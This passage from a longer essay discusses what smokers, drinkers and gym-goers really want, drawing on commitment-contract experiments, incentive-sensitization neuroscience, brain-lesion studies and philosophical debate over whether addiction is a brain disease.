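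In Becker and Murphy's model, a tax should make a smoker less happy, because he either pays more or gives up a pleasure he thought worth the price. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model it should also make him less happy, because he quits but still has to fight the craving. Only a smoker with present bias should be happier. The finding that likely smokers are happier after a tax rise is therefore one of the few that favour one model over the others, although it has weaknesses. Governments that raise cigarette taxes may also ban smoking in offices, and likely smokers might be happier for that reason. The result is also an average, so some contented smokers may simply have paid more. And a person can be happier without something he wanted. A man whose wife pours away his whisky may feel better by the end of the month, but it doesn't follow that he had wanted her to do it.

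### What a price leaves open

Suppose a clinic pays the smoker $15 a day to stay off cigarettes, and he does so for a month. We then know he could abstain for a month at that price, so his wife can reasonably reject the claim that he has no say in the matter. If he had kept smoking, we would know less, because he might have been unable to stop or might have wanted more money.

The smoker's success in abstaining for $15 a day doesn't show whether he values smoking or his health more, because the clinic's records would look the same either way. Someone who has never touched alcohol on principle might drink a glass of wine for $10,000. Hardly anyone would say that she had wanted to drink all along, or that her principles were an excuse. She acted against what she cares about because the offer was good. The smoker may likewise value smoking and have given up a pleasure for the money, or he may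 value his health and have used the money to do what he already wanted.

Asking whether he was glad of the scheme wouldn't help either, since even a contented smoker would be glad of $15 a day. It would be easier to tell the two men apart if the clinic offered no reward and proposed only to fine them each time they smoked, because the contented smoker would have no reason to sign.

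## Experiments in which people bind themselves

Researchers have offered smokers, drinkers and students contracts much like this fine. The contented smoker should refuse them, because he has one steady ranking of his options and can't gain by giving one up. Someone who pays to lose an option must expect either to choose it later against his present wishes or to suffer from having it within reach. Paying for a commitment device is therefore the best behavioural sign that someone wants to stop. Saying so in a survey is weaker evidence because it costs nothing, and so is abstaining for $15 a day, because the person may only want the money.

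Binding oneself is an imperfect sign of what a person really wants, because people sometimes do it with others in mind. A woman who locks up her savings may be keeping them from her husband, or from relatives who ask for loans. A smoker might stake money on quitting to convince his wife that he is serious.

### Smokers who stake their own money

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes an experiment on the island of Mindanao in the Philippines. Staff of a local bank approached 2,000 smokers and offered 781 of them, chosen at random, a savings account. Clients paid in at least 50 pesos, about $1, and could add to it for six months but not withdraw anything. They then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got their money back without interest. If they failed or didn't turn up, the bank gave it to charity. A bank employee also visited most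 clients weekly to collect their deposits.

Of the 781 smokers, 83 (11%) signed. Their balances averaged about 550 pesos by the end, roughly a fifth of a month's income. Giné and colleagues equate this with six months' spending on cigarettes, but by their own figures the clients smoked about 14 a day at a peso each, so it would have covered less than six weeks. Fifty-four of the 83 failed the test and lost what they had paid in.

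A smoker could pass the six-month test by abstaining for a few days beforehand, so Giné and colleagues rely more on a surprise test at twelve months, when nobody had money at stake. Without the offer, 9% to 15% of smokers passed, depending on how people who missed the test are counted. The offer raised the pass rate by 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points, a large effect given that nine in ten people refused it. Only 21 of the 83 people who opened an account passed at twelve months, so even if none of them would have quit otherwise, they account for at most 2.7 points. Either the estimate is somewhat high by chance, or hearing about the account encouraged some people who didn't open one.

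About 66% of the smokers who signed said they tried to avoid situations that made them want to smoke, against 51% of those who refused. We would expect this of sophisticated smokers, who foresee their own weakness, although the difference is less clear once other characteristics are taken into account. But 74% of the signers also predicted that they would quit within six months, against 48% of the others, and most of the signers who predicted this were wrong, which suggests that they underestimated their weakness.

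Giné and colleagues interviewed three clients in 2009. One man had first signed up because his wife had cancer and he wanted to save for her medicine. He and a woman had both stayed off cigarettes, but each thought they would have quit eventually without the account. Signing up was the best sign that a client wanted to quit, but in his case it may have come from the need to save for medicine.

Halpern, French and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, compared deposits with rewards. Their 2,538 participants worked for CVS Caremark, an American pharmacy company, or were friends or relatives of its employees. Some were offered about $800 for staying off cigarettes for six months. Others were offered a program in which they deposited $150 of their own money and would get it back, along with $650, if they succeeded. Nearly two-thirds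 of the participants had said they were seriously thinking of quitting within 30 days. Of the people offered a reward, 90.0% accepted, compared with only 13.7% of those asked for a deposit.

Deposits therefore did less good overall. After six months, 10.2% of everyone in the deposit programmes had abstained throughout, compared with 15.7% in the reward programmes and 6.0% of those who received only the usual help. Among people who accepted the programme they were offered, deposits did better, with 52.3% succeeding compared with 17.1% on rewards. Much of this gap must come from the kind of person who accepts a deposit. Halpern and colleagues tried to correct for this, and estimated that among smokers willing to accept either offer, the success rate would be 13.2 percentage points higher with deposits than with rewards. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 23, and the advantage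 could disappear if these smokers were more likely to quit to begin with than the researchers estimated.

Accepting this deposit is weaker evidence of a wish to stop than opening an account in Mindanao, because the American smokers could win money. If we treat the payments as all or nothing, a smoker who stood to lose $150 or gain $650 would come out ahead on average if his chance of quitting was above about 19%. A smoker with no particular wish to quit might therefore have accepted, while one who longed to quit but had failed four times might have thought his chances were lower than that and refused.

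### Drinkers who pay to be sober

Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, found far more demand for commitment among 229 male cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India. To join the study, they had to report drinking about three to nine standard drinks a day. For three weeks the men visited an office every evening and took a breathalyser test. One group received 90 rupees a visit, about $1.50, drunk or sober. Another received 60 rupees if they had been drinking and 120 if they were sober. A third group tried the sobriety incentives for three days, then chose each week between keeping them and taking a flat payment.

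The size of the flat payment determines what a man's choice shows. If he turns down a flat 90 rupees for the incentives, he may simply expect to be sober often enough to earn more. If he turns down 120, he can't gain, and he loses money whenever he drinks before a visit. If he turns down 150, he loses 30 rupees on a sober day and 90 on any other, or between 10% and 30% of a day's earnings. About half of the men chose the incentives over 120 rupees and about a third chose them over 150, which Becker and Murphy's rational addict would never do.

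Most people won't pay nearly as much to bind themselves. Schilbach cites an experiment in which 59% of American students were willing to restrict their later choices about work when it was free, but only 9% when it cost 25 cents. He suggests several reasons the drivers were different. The average driver had been drinking for over a decade and had plenty of experience of his own weakness. The men had also tried the incentives before choosing, and they were giving up payments from a study rather than money they had already earned. Some may have chosen the incentives to impress the staff, but the men made the choice three times, and the share who chose the incentives didn't fall as they learned what it cost them.

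The incentives increased the share of men who arrived sober by 13 percentage points, or about a third. Yet they drank almost as much as before, because most of those who responded to the incentives had put off drinking until after the visit. Perhaps they had wanted to be sober during the day and had no objection to drinking at night, in which case the contract did what they wanted. Or perhaps they wanted to drink less and the contract failed, since it penalised drinking only before the test. Many told the surveyors that they wanted to drink less, which favours the second reading, but we can't tell from their choice of contract which reading is right.

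### Deadlines and daily limits

The student with the thesis chapter could take the obvious step of setting herself an earlier deadline. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch tested this in 2002 with executives who had to write three papers for a course. In one class of 51, each student could choose a deadline for each paper. The deadlines were binding, and a paper lost 1% of its grade for each day it was late. A student with a steady ranking should have chosen the last day of term for all three, because she could still have handed them in early. Thirty-seven of the 51 chose earlier deadlines.

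Students in another class, where the teacher had spaced the deadlines evenly, got better marks. Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that people know they procrastinate and will risk penalties to prevent it, but don't set their deadlines as well as they could. In their proofreading experiment, people with evenly spaced deadlines also caught the most errors, followed by people who set their own and then people with a single final deadline.

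Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman later repeated the test with students who had to complete several tasks by a fixed date. According to Schilbach's survey of such experiments, between 31% and 62% set themselves deadlines. But the students with deadlines were no more likely to finish. So people seem fairly consistent in wanting deadlines, even though deadlines don't reliably help them. If our student set a deadline and missed it, she could still have wanted to write the chapter but misjudged what would make her do it. She could also have set it to look keen to her supervisor, or to feel briefly that she had made progress.

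People bind themselves most readily when doing so costs nothing and is easy to reverse. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave some American smartphone users an app that let them set daily time limits on Facebook, Instagram and other apps. Users could loosen a limit, but the change took effect only the next day. Most people who had this option used it, although nobody paid them to, and they spent about a sixth less time on the apps than people without it. Allcott and his co-authors estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Like Kleinberg and colleagues in their model of the impulsive scroller, they treat what a person would choose in advance as authoritative.

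### Why so few people sign

The smokers' low take-up is hard to reconcile with the surveys. If two-thirds of smokers want to quit, and a deposit helps them do it, more than one in seven or eight should accept one. The Institute of Economic Affairs could argue that the smokers who refused the contract didn't mean it when they said they wanted to quit.

In Mindanao, however, only 18% of the 781 smokers who heard about the account wanted to stop now, though 73% wanted to stop at some time in their lives. This explains part of the low take-up. But according to Giné and colleagues' figures, about 139 smokers said they wanted to stop now, and only about 24 of them signed. The other five-sixths turned down a device designed to help them stop. Either they didn't mean what they said or they had some other reason to refuse.

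Some of the people who refused the account were probably naive, and so saw no use for a penalty. Almost half of the refusers predicted that they would quit within six months, yet only around a tenth of the smokers in the control group passed the test by then. The refusers were evidently too optimistic, which is compatible with a sincere wish to quit. The owner of the furniture shop would have a similar difficulty. He could ask his wife to open the bank's letters every Friday, but he would first have to notice that he was avoiding them.

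People who understand themselves better may refuse commitment devices because they are risky. David Laibson, whose formula for present bias made these devices popular among economists, argued in 2015 that even sophisticated people will often reject them if their circumstances may change. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, work out a simple case. Suppose a visit to the gym brings a woman a later benefit b. The effort it takes on the day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, depending on her work, health and the weather. She believes that on the day she will value the later benefit at only a fraction β̃ of its worth, so she expects to go if the effort is below β̃b.

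If she binds herself to go whatever happens, she gains on days when the effort is between β̃b and b, because the visit is worth making and she would have skipped it. She loses on days when the effort is above b, because she would have been right to stay at home. She should therefore bind herself only if

(1 − β̃)b ≥ 1 − b.

The left side is the share of days on which she would stay at home out of weakness, and the right side is the share on which she would stay at home for good reason. If β̃ is 0.5, she knows that she undervalues the future by half, but she should still refuse to bind herself if staying at home is the better choice on more than a third of days. If β̃ is 0.8, the threshold falls to a sixth.

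A smoker has less reason to want exceptions, since few circumstances make smoking a good idea. But he may know that a bereavement or a bad month at work would send him back to cigarettes, and a deposit contract would then take his money as well. The phone limits and the Chennai incentives had easy terms, which may explain why so many people chose them. A driver in Chennai who drank at a cousin's wedding lost 60 rupees and could start again the next day.

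People who sign may also misjudge themselves. John argues in *When Commitment Fails* that commitment benefits people who fully understand their self-control problem but may harm those who only partly understand it. John let people on low incomes design their own savings plan and choose the penalty for abandoning it. The paper reports that 55% of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had chosen penalties too small to keep them to the plan. People who see no problem don't sign, and neither do people who expect to fail despite the penalty. This leaves those who recognise the problem but underestimate it, which would also explain why about two-thirds of the clients in Mindanao lost their deposits.

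A refusal therefore tells us little about whether someone wants to stop.

### Contracts to exercise less

Accepting a commitment contract seems more informative than refusing one, since only someone with a self-control problem should want to restrict himself. Carrera and colleagues tested this with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. They offered each member a choice between $80 outright and $80 only if the member visited the gym at least 8 times in the next four weeks, and repeated the offer with thresholds of 12 and 16 visits. The conditional payment was never larger, so a member whose preferences stayed the same over time had no reason to prefer it. 64% chose it for 8 visits, 49% for 12 and 32% for 16. Members whom the researchers then put on the 12-visit contract made about 3.5 more visits over the four weeks than they otherwise would have.

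Carrera and colleagues also offered the members $80 on condition that they went to the gym fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27% and 34% accepted. People who expected to exceed the limit accepted almost as often as people who expected to stay within it. Carrera and colleagues report in a later version of their paper that about half of those who signed up to exercise more also signed up to exercise less. Most researchers would have offered only the contracts to exercise more, and concluded that people want to exercise more and know that they need help.

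Hardly anyone struggles both to go to the gym enough and to avoid going too much. Someone who skips the gym in some weeks and overdoes it in others would want a contract with both a minimum and a maximum, and such people wouldn't make up half of those who signed. Carrera and colleagues considered whether the members had confused the two kinds of contract or stopped paying attention, and rejected both explanations. They think that many people find such offers hard to evaluate and misjudge them, and that some like to say yes, feel pressure to do so, or assume that researchers wouldn't offer them something worthless.

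Mistakes can produce a lot of signatures when few people want a contract. Suppose that 5% of people want it and that everyone chooses wrongly one time in ten. Then 14% will sign: 4.5% who want the contract and 9.5% who don't. That is more than the 11% who signed in Mindanao. If the signatures were the only evidence from that experiment, we couldn't rule out that most of the clients who signed did so by mistake.

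But the clients in Mindanao also had to keep paying. Four out of five added money after opening the account, and those who passed the six-month test had made an average of 21 deposits. Somebody might sign a form to please a bank employee, but he is unlikely to make 21 deposits without wanting to quit. Those who failed averaged seven deposits, and it is harder to say whether they wanted to quit and lost heart or had never wanted it much.

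The rickshaw drivers' choices also don't seem random. Men who expected to be sober more often under the incentives were more likely to choose them, and so were men whose sobriety had already improved. However, Schilbach never offered to pay anyone for arriving drunk. If a quarter of the drivers had accepted that offer too, we would be less sure that the third who gave up 30 rupees a day did so because they wanted to be sober.

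Carrera and colleagues propose a better measure of how much people want to change. Suppose a gym member expects to go eight times in the next month. An offer to pay her an extra dollar for each visit is then worth about $8 in cash. If she would give up $10 for it, she values something besides the cash, presumably the additional visits it would lead her to make. Members in the experiment valued these additional visits at $1.78 to $3.00 each. Some people will overvalue the offer and others undervalue it, but such errors tend to cancel out in an average, which they don't do in a yes-or-no choice if most people would be right to say no.

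On average, then, the members did want to exercise more than they expected to, but this measure didn't predict who would sign a contract. When the researchers told some members how often they had been to the gym, and warned them that people tend to overestimate this, fewer of them signed contracts to exercise more. We would expect this from Laibson's argument, because a penalty looks more dangerous to someone with a realistic idea of how often he will fail. So an individual's signature is poor evidence of what he wants, even where the group as a whole wants what the contract is meant to help it do.

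Carrera and colleagues also estimate that the average member who took the 12-visit contract ended up $18.69 worse off. Many missed the threshold and lost the $80, while others put off their visits and crammed them in at the end of the month.

### Which self has the last word

Suppose the smoker opens an account like the one in Mindanao, pays in every week, and isn't doing it for his wife. By paying in on Sunday, he shows that he wants his later self not to smoke. On Thursday evening he lights a cigarette, knowing it will cost him the deposit, which shows that he wants the cigarette more. To conclude that he really wants to quit, we must also assume that Sunday's preference has more authority than Thursday's.

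Schelling gave an example in which this premise is hard to accept. A pregnant woman asks her doctor in advance to withhold anaesthetic during the birth, even if she begs for it. During labour, she begs for it. The doctor can't find out which request to obey by asking her again, and the first request isn't more hers just because she made it first. The woman in labour also knows how much it hurts, which the earlier woman could only imagine. Similarly, the man who signs on Sunday isn't in withdrawal, and he commits somebody else, or at least himself at another time, to go through it.

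An obvious reason to side with the smoker on Sunday is that he is calm. The Chennai experiment offers a clear version of this contrast, because some men chose their contracts while drunk. The more alcohol they had in their blood, the less likely they were to choose the incentives. Schilbach allows that drink may have changed what they wanted, or that the incentives may have worked less well for the men who arrived drunk. He also found that men with the incentives saved over 50% more money at the office than the control group, although they earned about the same. He concludes that alcohol itself makes people neglect the future. If so, the sober man and the drunk man want different things, and most of us would side with the sober one because we already think that drink impairs judgment. The men's choices alone would also fit the view that drink frees them from worrying about money.

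Another approach is to ask people who have experienced both the habit and abstinence. At the end of the study, Schilbach offered the contracts to all the drivers. Those who had spent two weeks under the incentives were about 14 percentage points more likely to accept the costlier versions than those who had never had them. They knew what it was like to go without a drink until evening, so their preference was probably better informed than a first-time guess. In Mindanao, one client whom Giné and colleagues interviewed passed her test, stayed off cigarettes for a year and then relapsed. She worked in a go-go bar where customers kept offering her cigarettes, and said, "there are so many temptations." She wasn't sure that she would sign again. If later approval gives a contract authority, the drivers' contracts have more authority than hers.

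Approval after the fact can mislead too, because people get used to things and like to think they chose well. We also can't always side with the self who makes the rules. A woman with anorexia may padlock her refrigerator and give away the key so that she can't eat in the evening. Like a smoker who throws away his cigarettes, she gives up an option while she is calm because she expects to be tempted. Yet few people would say that she really wants to go hungry and that eating would be weakness. People side with the smoker's earlier self and against hers because they think smoking is bad for him and eating is good for her.

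The choice between these premises matters for the student but hardly for the smoker, because quitting cigarettes has such clear benefits. If the student gave a friend $100 to keep unless she finished the chapter by Friday, she would show that, on the day she handed over the money, she wanted to finish it. Arpaly's Emily, who was miserable doing the doctorate she had always thought it best to do, might well have made the same deal.

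## Laboratory and clinical evidence about craving and enjoyment

Since 1993, the neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have argued that drugs can strengthen wanting, the pull toward a reward, without adding to liking, the pleasure taken in it. On their view, a man could crave cigarettes more every year while enjoying them no more than he did at nineteen. If they are right, the smoker who forfeits his deposit by lighting a cigarette on Thursday may not expect to enjoy it.

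### Rats that enjoyed sugar and would not eat

In the 1980s, most researchers believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that they believed it too until they saw the results of experiments on rats. Rats can't report pleasure, so the experimenters watched their faces. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do.

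Rats deprived of dopamine still licked their lips at sweet tastes, which is evidence that dopamine doesn't produce pleasure. Drugs that blocked dopamine didn't change how rats reacted to sweetness. The experimenters also used a nerve poison to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain, 98–99% in some animals. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they licked their lips as usual when the experimenters ran a sweet solution into their mouths. They could also learn to dislike the taste, so the lip-licking wasn't a fixed response to sugar. When the experimenters instead stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food harder but showed no more sign of enjoying it.

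Robinson and Berridge explained addiction by combining these results with the finding that, in vulnerable people, repeated bouts of drug use make the dopamine system more reactive for months or years after the last dose. When these people encounter something they associate with the drug, such as a familiar bar, they feel a surge of "wanting", whether or not they still like the drug much. This would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended.

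Researchers put "wanting" in quotation marks because they don't mean it in the everyday sense. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that "wanting" can be unconscious and needn't be directed at any goal. A man who says he doesn't want a cigarette may therefore be right, in the ordinary sense of "want", even if the sight of the packet pulls at him more strongly than ever.

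Researchers have made rats "want" something painful by stimulating part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, when the rats encountered a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Ordinary rats avoid the rod after one or two shocks. The stimulated rats touched it repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although the shocks still seemed to hurt them.

The experiments show that pursuing a reward and reacting to it with apparent pleasure have partly separate causes in the brain. It is less certain what the rat feels, since it might lick its lips without feeling anything. The researchers also infer "wanting" from what the rat does, much as an economist infers a preference from a purchase.

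### Patients who began to gamble

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine cells, so researchers can study people with too little dopamine. Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which Parkinson's patients, including apathetic ones, rated the taste of sugar and milkshakes as highly as people without the disease did. Unmedicated patients are also less likely than other people to misuse drugs or gamble compulsively.

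Some medicines for Parkinson's disease act directly on dopamine receptors. Up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating or pursuit of sex. Other patients crave their medicine, take far more than the prescribed dose and visit several neurologists to get it. They don't necessarily like it more than other patients do. In one scanning study, the patients whose brains released the most dopamine after a dose reported wanting the medicine most compulsively, but they didn't report liking it more.

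This is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of addicts with other people, because the patients developed the urges after taking the medicine. The urges also usually fade when a doctor lowers the dose. But most patients never become compulsive gamblers, and those who do already had a damaged dopamine system, so an ordinary smoker's craving may arise differently.

A retired teacher who starts gambling after taking such a medicine is much like Alexander's imaginary victim of a machine that beams urges into his head. Most people would say that she doesn't really want to gamble. But if the medicine also revived her interest in the garden she had neglected since she became ill, nobody would tell her that she doesn't really want to garden. Both desires depend on the same medicine, so observers must be judging them by something other than their cause, such as how well each desire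 fits the rest of her life and whether she is glad to have it.

People who take drugs often come to want them more without liking them less. A ten-year study of drinkers found that those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. In 2020 the philosopher Hanna Pickard criticised Robinson and Berridge, arguing that there is little evidence that addicts enjoy their drugs less. Robinson and Berridge reply that their theory never required a decline in liking, only that wanting should increase more than liking. They accept some blame for the misunderstanding because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking declining.

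An experiment with cocaine users suggests that "wanting" can also go unnoticed. The users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both were worthless and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Robinson and Berridge count this as "wanting" without conscious desire or pleasure. The users may have felt something too faint to describe, but they were wrong about which button they preferred.

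This weakens the inference that a smoker who feels a strong pull to smoke gets great pleasure from it. In the worked example, a man's pleasure from a cigarette was worth 6 and the harm 10. Suppose years of smoking have added 5 to the pull of each cigarette and nothing to the pleasure. He then acts as if the pleasure were worth 11, and smokes. An economist who inferred his pleasure from his choices would conclude that each cigarette leaves him 1 better off, when it leaves him 4 worse off.

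But the theory doesn't show that the smoker is like this. He may enjoy his cigarettes enormously and value them too. Robinson and Berridge themselves say that many people use drugs for pleasure, company or relief and never become sensitised. The smoker may also have some cigarettes without craving them. Robinson and Berridge quote the psychologist Edwin Guthrie, who was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a smoke when the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking.

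*Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* calls the theory useful but incomplete, because it focuses on increased motivation and neglects what normally limits that motivation. Robinson and Berridge agree that poor self-control matters, but think that excessive wanting makes so much self-control necessary.

### Misjudging a craving in advance

Craving varies with circumstances. Robinson and Berridge report that flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving during a long flight until it is nearly over and they will soon be able to smoke. A smoker asked mid-flight might sincerely say that he didn't much care whether he smoked.

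In 2008, Michael Sayette, George Loewenstein and their co-authors tested how well smokers predict their own cravings. They asked smokers how much money they would want for delaying a cigarette at a later session, when they would be craving one. The smokers who answered while they weren't craving asked for less than they ended up wanting at that session. Those who answered during a craving didn't make this mistake. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* cites similar errors about thirst and about performing a mime in public, so people can misjudge themselves this way without being addicted.

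Gary Badger and his co-authors had done a related experiment in 2007 with heroin users who were taking buprenorphine, a medicine that relieves craving for opioids. The patients valued an extra dose more highly just before their regular dose than just after it, even when the extra dose would come several days later.

The extra dose would do a patient the same good next week whether he priced it before or after today's medicine, so his two prices can't both be right. He may overvalue it while craving because he wrongly expects to feel just as bad next week, or he may undervalue it once he is comfortable because he has forgotten how bad craving feels. We can't tell from the prices which mistake he made.

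Sayette and Loewenstein checked their smokers' predictions against what happened and found that the calm smokers had mispredicted how much they would want a cigarette. That doesn't show they were wrong about how much a cigarette is worth. A sober man may underestimate how much he will want to drive home after six drinks, but nobody would take that as a reason to let him drive. As with the woman who padlocks her refrigerator, people decide which state of mind to trust by what they think is good for the person.

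The calm smokers' errors also pose a problem for Watson's appeal to a cool moment, because a person may know least about his craving when he is calm. Such errors may help explain why so many of the smokers in Mindanao lost their deposits. They signed while calm, and may have thought that a few hundred pesos would outweigh a craving they couldn't then feel. The student could make the same mistake if she plans on Sunday evening to write on Monday and has forgotten how much she dreads an empty page.

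### When the urge disappears

For a few smokers, a stroke has removed the craving, roughly as the imaginary pill would. In 2007, Nasir Naqvi and his colleagues compared 69 people who smoked when they suffered brain damage. In 19 of them, the damage included the insula, a region deep in the side of the brain that helps people sense the state of their bodies. Thirteen of the 19 quit, and 12 of those 13 quit immediately and easily, without relapsing or feeling any further urge to smoke. Among the other 50 smokers, 19 quit, but only four found it that easy.

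Fear after a stroke is unlikely to explain the difference, because the smokers with damage elsewhere had good reason to be afraid too. Naqvi and his colleagues relied on what people remembered, sometimes years later, but other researchers have since followed patients over time. According to *The insula in nicotine use disorder*, a study of 156 smokers in hospital after a stroke found that those with insula damage were more likely to abstain for three months, and had fewer cravings and withdrawal symptoms. Some smokers with insula damage do relapse, but *The Insula* reports that they tend to stay off cigarettes for longer first.

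Damage outside the insula can also end the urge to smoke. Jing, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Disruption of Cigarette Smoking Addiction After Dorsal Striatum Damage*, found the same effect in the dorsal striatum, but after contacting 608 patients they could recruit only 11 smokers with damage there and 20 for comparison. *Brain lesions disrupting addiction map to a common human brain circuit* combined two groups of 67 and 62 smokers and found that the lesions that ended addiction were in many different places but belonged to a single network. These findings support the view that craving has a physical basis, which hardly anyone disputes, but they don't identify which desires belong to the person.

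One of Naqvi's patients, known as N, smoked more than 40 cigarettes a day, enjoyed them very much, and had never tried or intended to stop. After a stroke at 28, he never smoked again. He said that his "body forgot the urge to smoke", and the smell of a hospital roommate who smoked disgusted him so much that he asked to change rooms.

N had been perfectly content with his urge to smoke before he lost it. It is more natural to say that he used to want to smoke and now doesn't than that he never really wanted the cigarettes he enjoyed. If losing an urge showed that it had never been a person's own, a musician who lost interest in music after a stroke would never have loved it. Our smoker has tried to quit four times, so he would probably be relieved if he had the same stroke. His relief would be some evidence of what he had wanted, but he would be judging the craving after losing it, and N's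 disgust shows how much a person's opinion of cigarettes can change with the craving.

N's case shows that a heavy smoker can lose the urge to smoke overnight without deciding to quit. It doesn't show how often this happens. Naqvi needed the comparison with other patients to show that the damage to N's insula was the cause, because other things also changed when N had the stroke.

Researchers also began to study semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, after some patients said they had lost interest in drinking. The first randomised trial of the drug for alcohol use disorder, *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, appeared in 2025. Christian Hendershot and his colleagues gave 48 adults weekly injections of either a low dose of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* reports that those on semaglutide drank less when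 offered alcohol in the laboratory, had fewer drinks on the days they drank, and felt less craving. But they didn't drink on fewer days.

Later semaglutide trials have also found less craving and less heavy drinking, but *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* reports that the results vary with the measure used. It also discusses whether the drug makes alcohol less rewarding or works through weight loss or aversion. Someone who drinks less because he feels sick may still crave alcohol. In the 2025 trial, participants on semaglutide lost about 5% of their weight, so some may have guessed they were getting the real drug.

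Craving and drinking diverged more clearly in a trial of exenatide, an older drug of the same type. It reduced the brain's response to pictures of alcohol but didn't reduce heavy drinking overall, although it may have helped people with obesity. *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* reports that only 58 of the 127 patients finished the trial, which makes the result hard to interpret. The brain's response to a picture of beer may have little to do with how much a person drinks at home.

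The drinkers in Hendershot's trial weren't seeking treatment, so some may have been as content as N was. Semaglutide also reduces hunger, and people don't conclude from this that patients had never really wanted to eat.

### Whether addiction is a brain disease

Supporters of the brain-disease account think such evidence confirms that addicts are ill and don't simply choose badly. Alan Leshner, then director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, gave the best-known statement of the account in 1997. Fitzpatrick (2025), in *Addiction Revisited*, describes its central claim as being that addiction results from disordered brain function, so researchers must concentrate on the brain to make progress. Leshner also hoped that seeing addiction this way would make the public less punitive. On this account, when the smoker says he wants to quit, we should believe him and attribute his smoking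 to the disease.

Pickard, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, began to doubt that addiction is a brain disease while working part time in a British clinic for people with personality disorders, many of whom were also addicted. In Overthink's *Addiction with Hanna Pickard*, she describes how a patient would sign a contract to stop using drugs or alcohol. The rest of the group wrote messages of support on it, and the patient carried it around and rang the others when struggling. The contract helped many patients, though not all, and Pickard thought a piece of paper couldn't possibly cure a brain disease.

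Pickard's argument is weaker than it sounds, because people can manage diseases that they can't cure. A diabetic might also eat better after promising friends that he would. But the contracts count against the stronger claim that the disease compels people to take drugs whatever reasons they have to stop. Pickard also argues that scientists don't yet have a good account of what a healthy brain is like, so they can't easily say which brains are diseased. She accepts that brain pathology may explain some people's drug use, but denies that it explains everyone's.

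On Philosophy Talk's *What Is Addiction?* (2026), the host Josh Landy suggested the two views are compatible, since drug use might go wrong because something has gone wrong in the brain. Pickard replied that this treats brain disease as a possible cause of addiction, whereas the brain-disease account says that addiction is a brain disease. If that were true by definition, nobody could be addicted without a brain disease, and there would be no point in looking for other causes. Landy had also raised the argument that addiction must be a disease because medicines for it work. But a medicine can change a desire without curing anything, as semaglutide does with hunger.

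Richard Holton and Berridge took a middle position in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (2013). Normally, someone who finds that she no longer enjoys a food soon stops wanting it. Holton and Berridge argue that an addict's craving is largely unaffected by such discoveries, or by his opinion of what is good for him. He can hate the drug, expect little pleasure from it and still crave it. Yet he can sometimes resist through self-control, so he isn't simply compelled. On this view, the smoker's craving is poor evidence of what he values, and it doesn't excuse every cigarette he smokes.

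In their later review, Robinson and Berridge call something similar "motivational compulsion". They contrast it with Aristotle's example of a man carried off by the wind, who contributes nothing to what happens to him. They write that a motivational compulsion "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it". People can resist it many times, but few can resist it every time. Suppose the smoker feels twenty urges a day and has a 99% chance of resisting each one. He then has an 82% chance of getting through a day without smoking, a 24% chance for a week, and about one chance in 400 for a month. Real urges usually become rarer as the weeks pass, so his chances would be better. Even so, he could give in this month despite being able to resist almost any particular cigarette.

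Someone who regards addiction as a choice can accept all of this and still refuse to call it compulsion, so the disagreement is partly about the word "compulsion". The meaning of "distorts" is also unclear, because we can't recognise a distorted choice without some idea of an undistorted one. A baby's cry seizes its mother's attention and moves her to act at once, and argument hardly changes its effect on her. But few people would say that it distorts her choices, because they think she ought to care about the baby.

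### What a drug does for the person who takes it

Pickard (2026), in *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, asks what the drug does for the addict, whereas theories of craving mostly assume that he would be better off without it and knows this. She treats addiction as drug use that continues despite severe and evident harm and counts profoundly against the person's own good. She argues that people persist for many reasons. Some want relief from a miserable life, and others from a self they can't bear. Some want to harm themselves, or even to die. Some are in denial about the harm drugs are doing to them, and some struggle with cravings.

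For others, being an addict is part of who they are. Pickard quotes Jake, a cocaine user and patient of the doctor Gabor Maté. Jake says he cares more about the drug than about the people he loves, and adds, "I don't know who to be without it." If he stopped, he would lose his daily routine and his sense of himself, as well as the drug.

Pickard cites an informal study by the psychologist Robert West as evidence that identity matters. West asked long-term smokers who had quit that week whether they thought of themselves as smokers or ex-smokers, and half gave each answer. Six months later, half of the self-described ex-smokers were still not smoking, while all the self-described smokers had relapsed. Pickard infers that calling yourself an ex-smoker helps you become one. However, people who found the first few days easy may have been more willing to call themselves ex-smokers, and more likely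 to succeed whatever they called themselves. Pickard reports that larger studies also link a non-smoking identity with abstinence, but she regards this research as preliminary.

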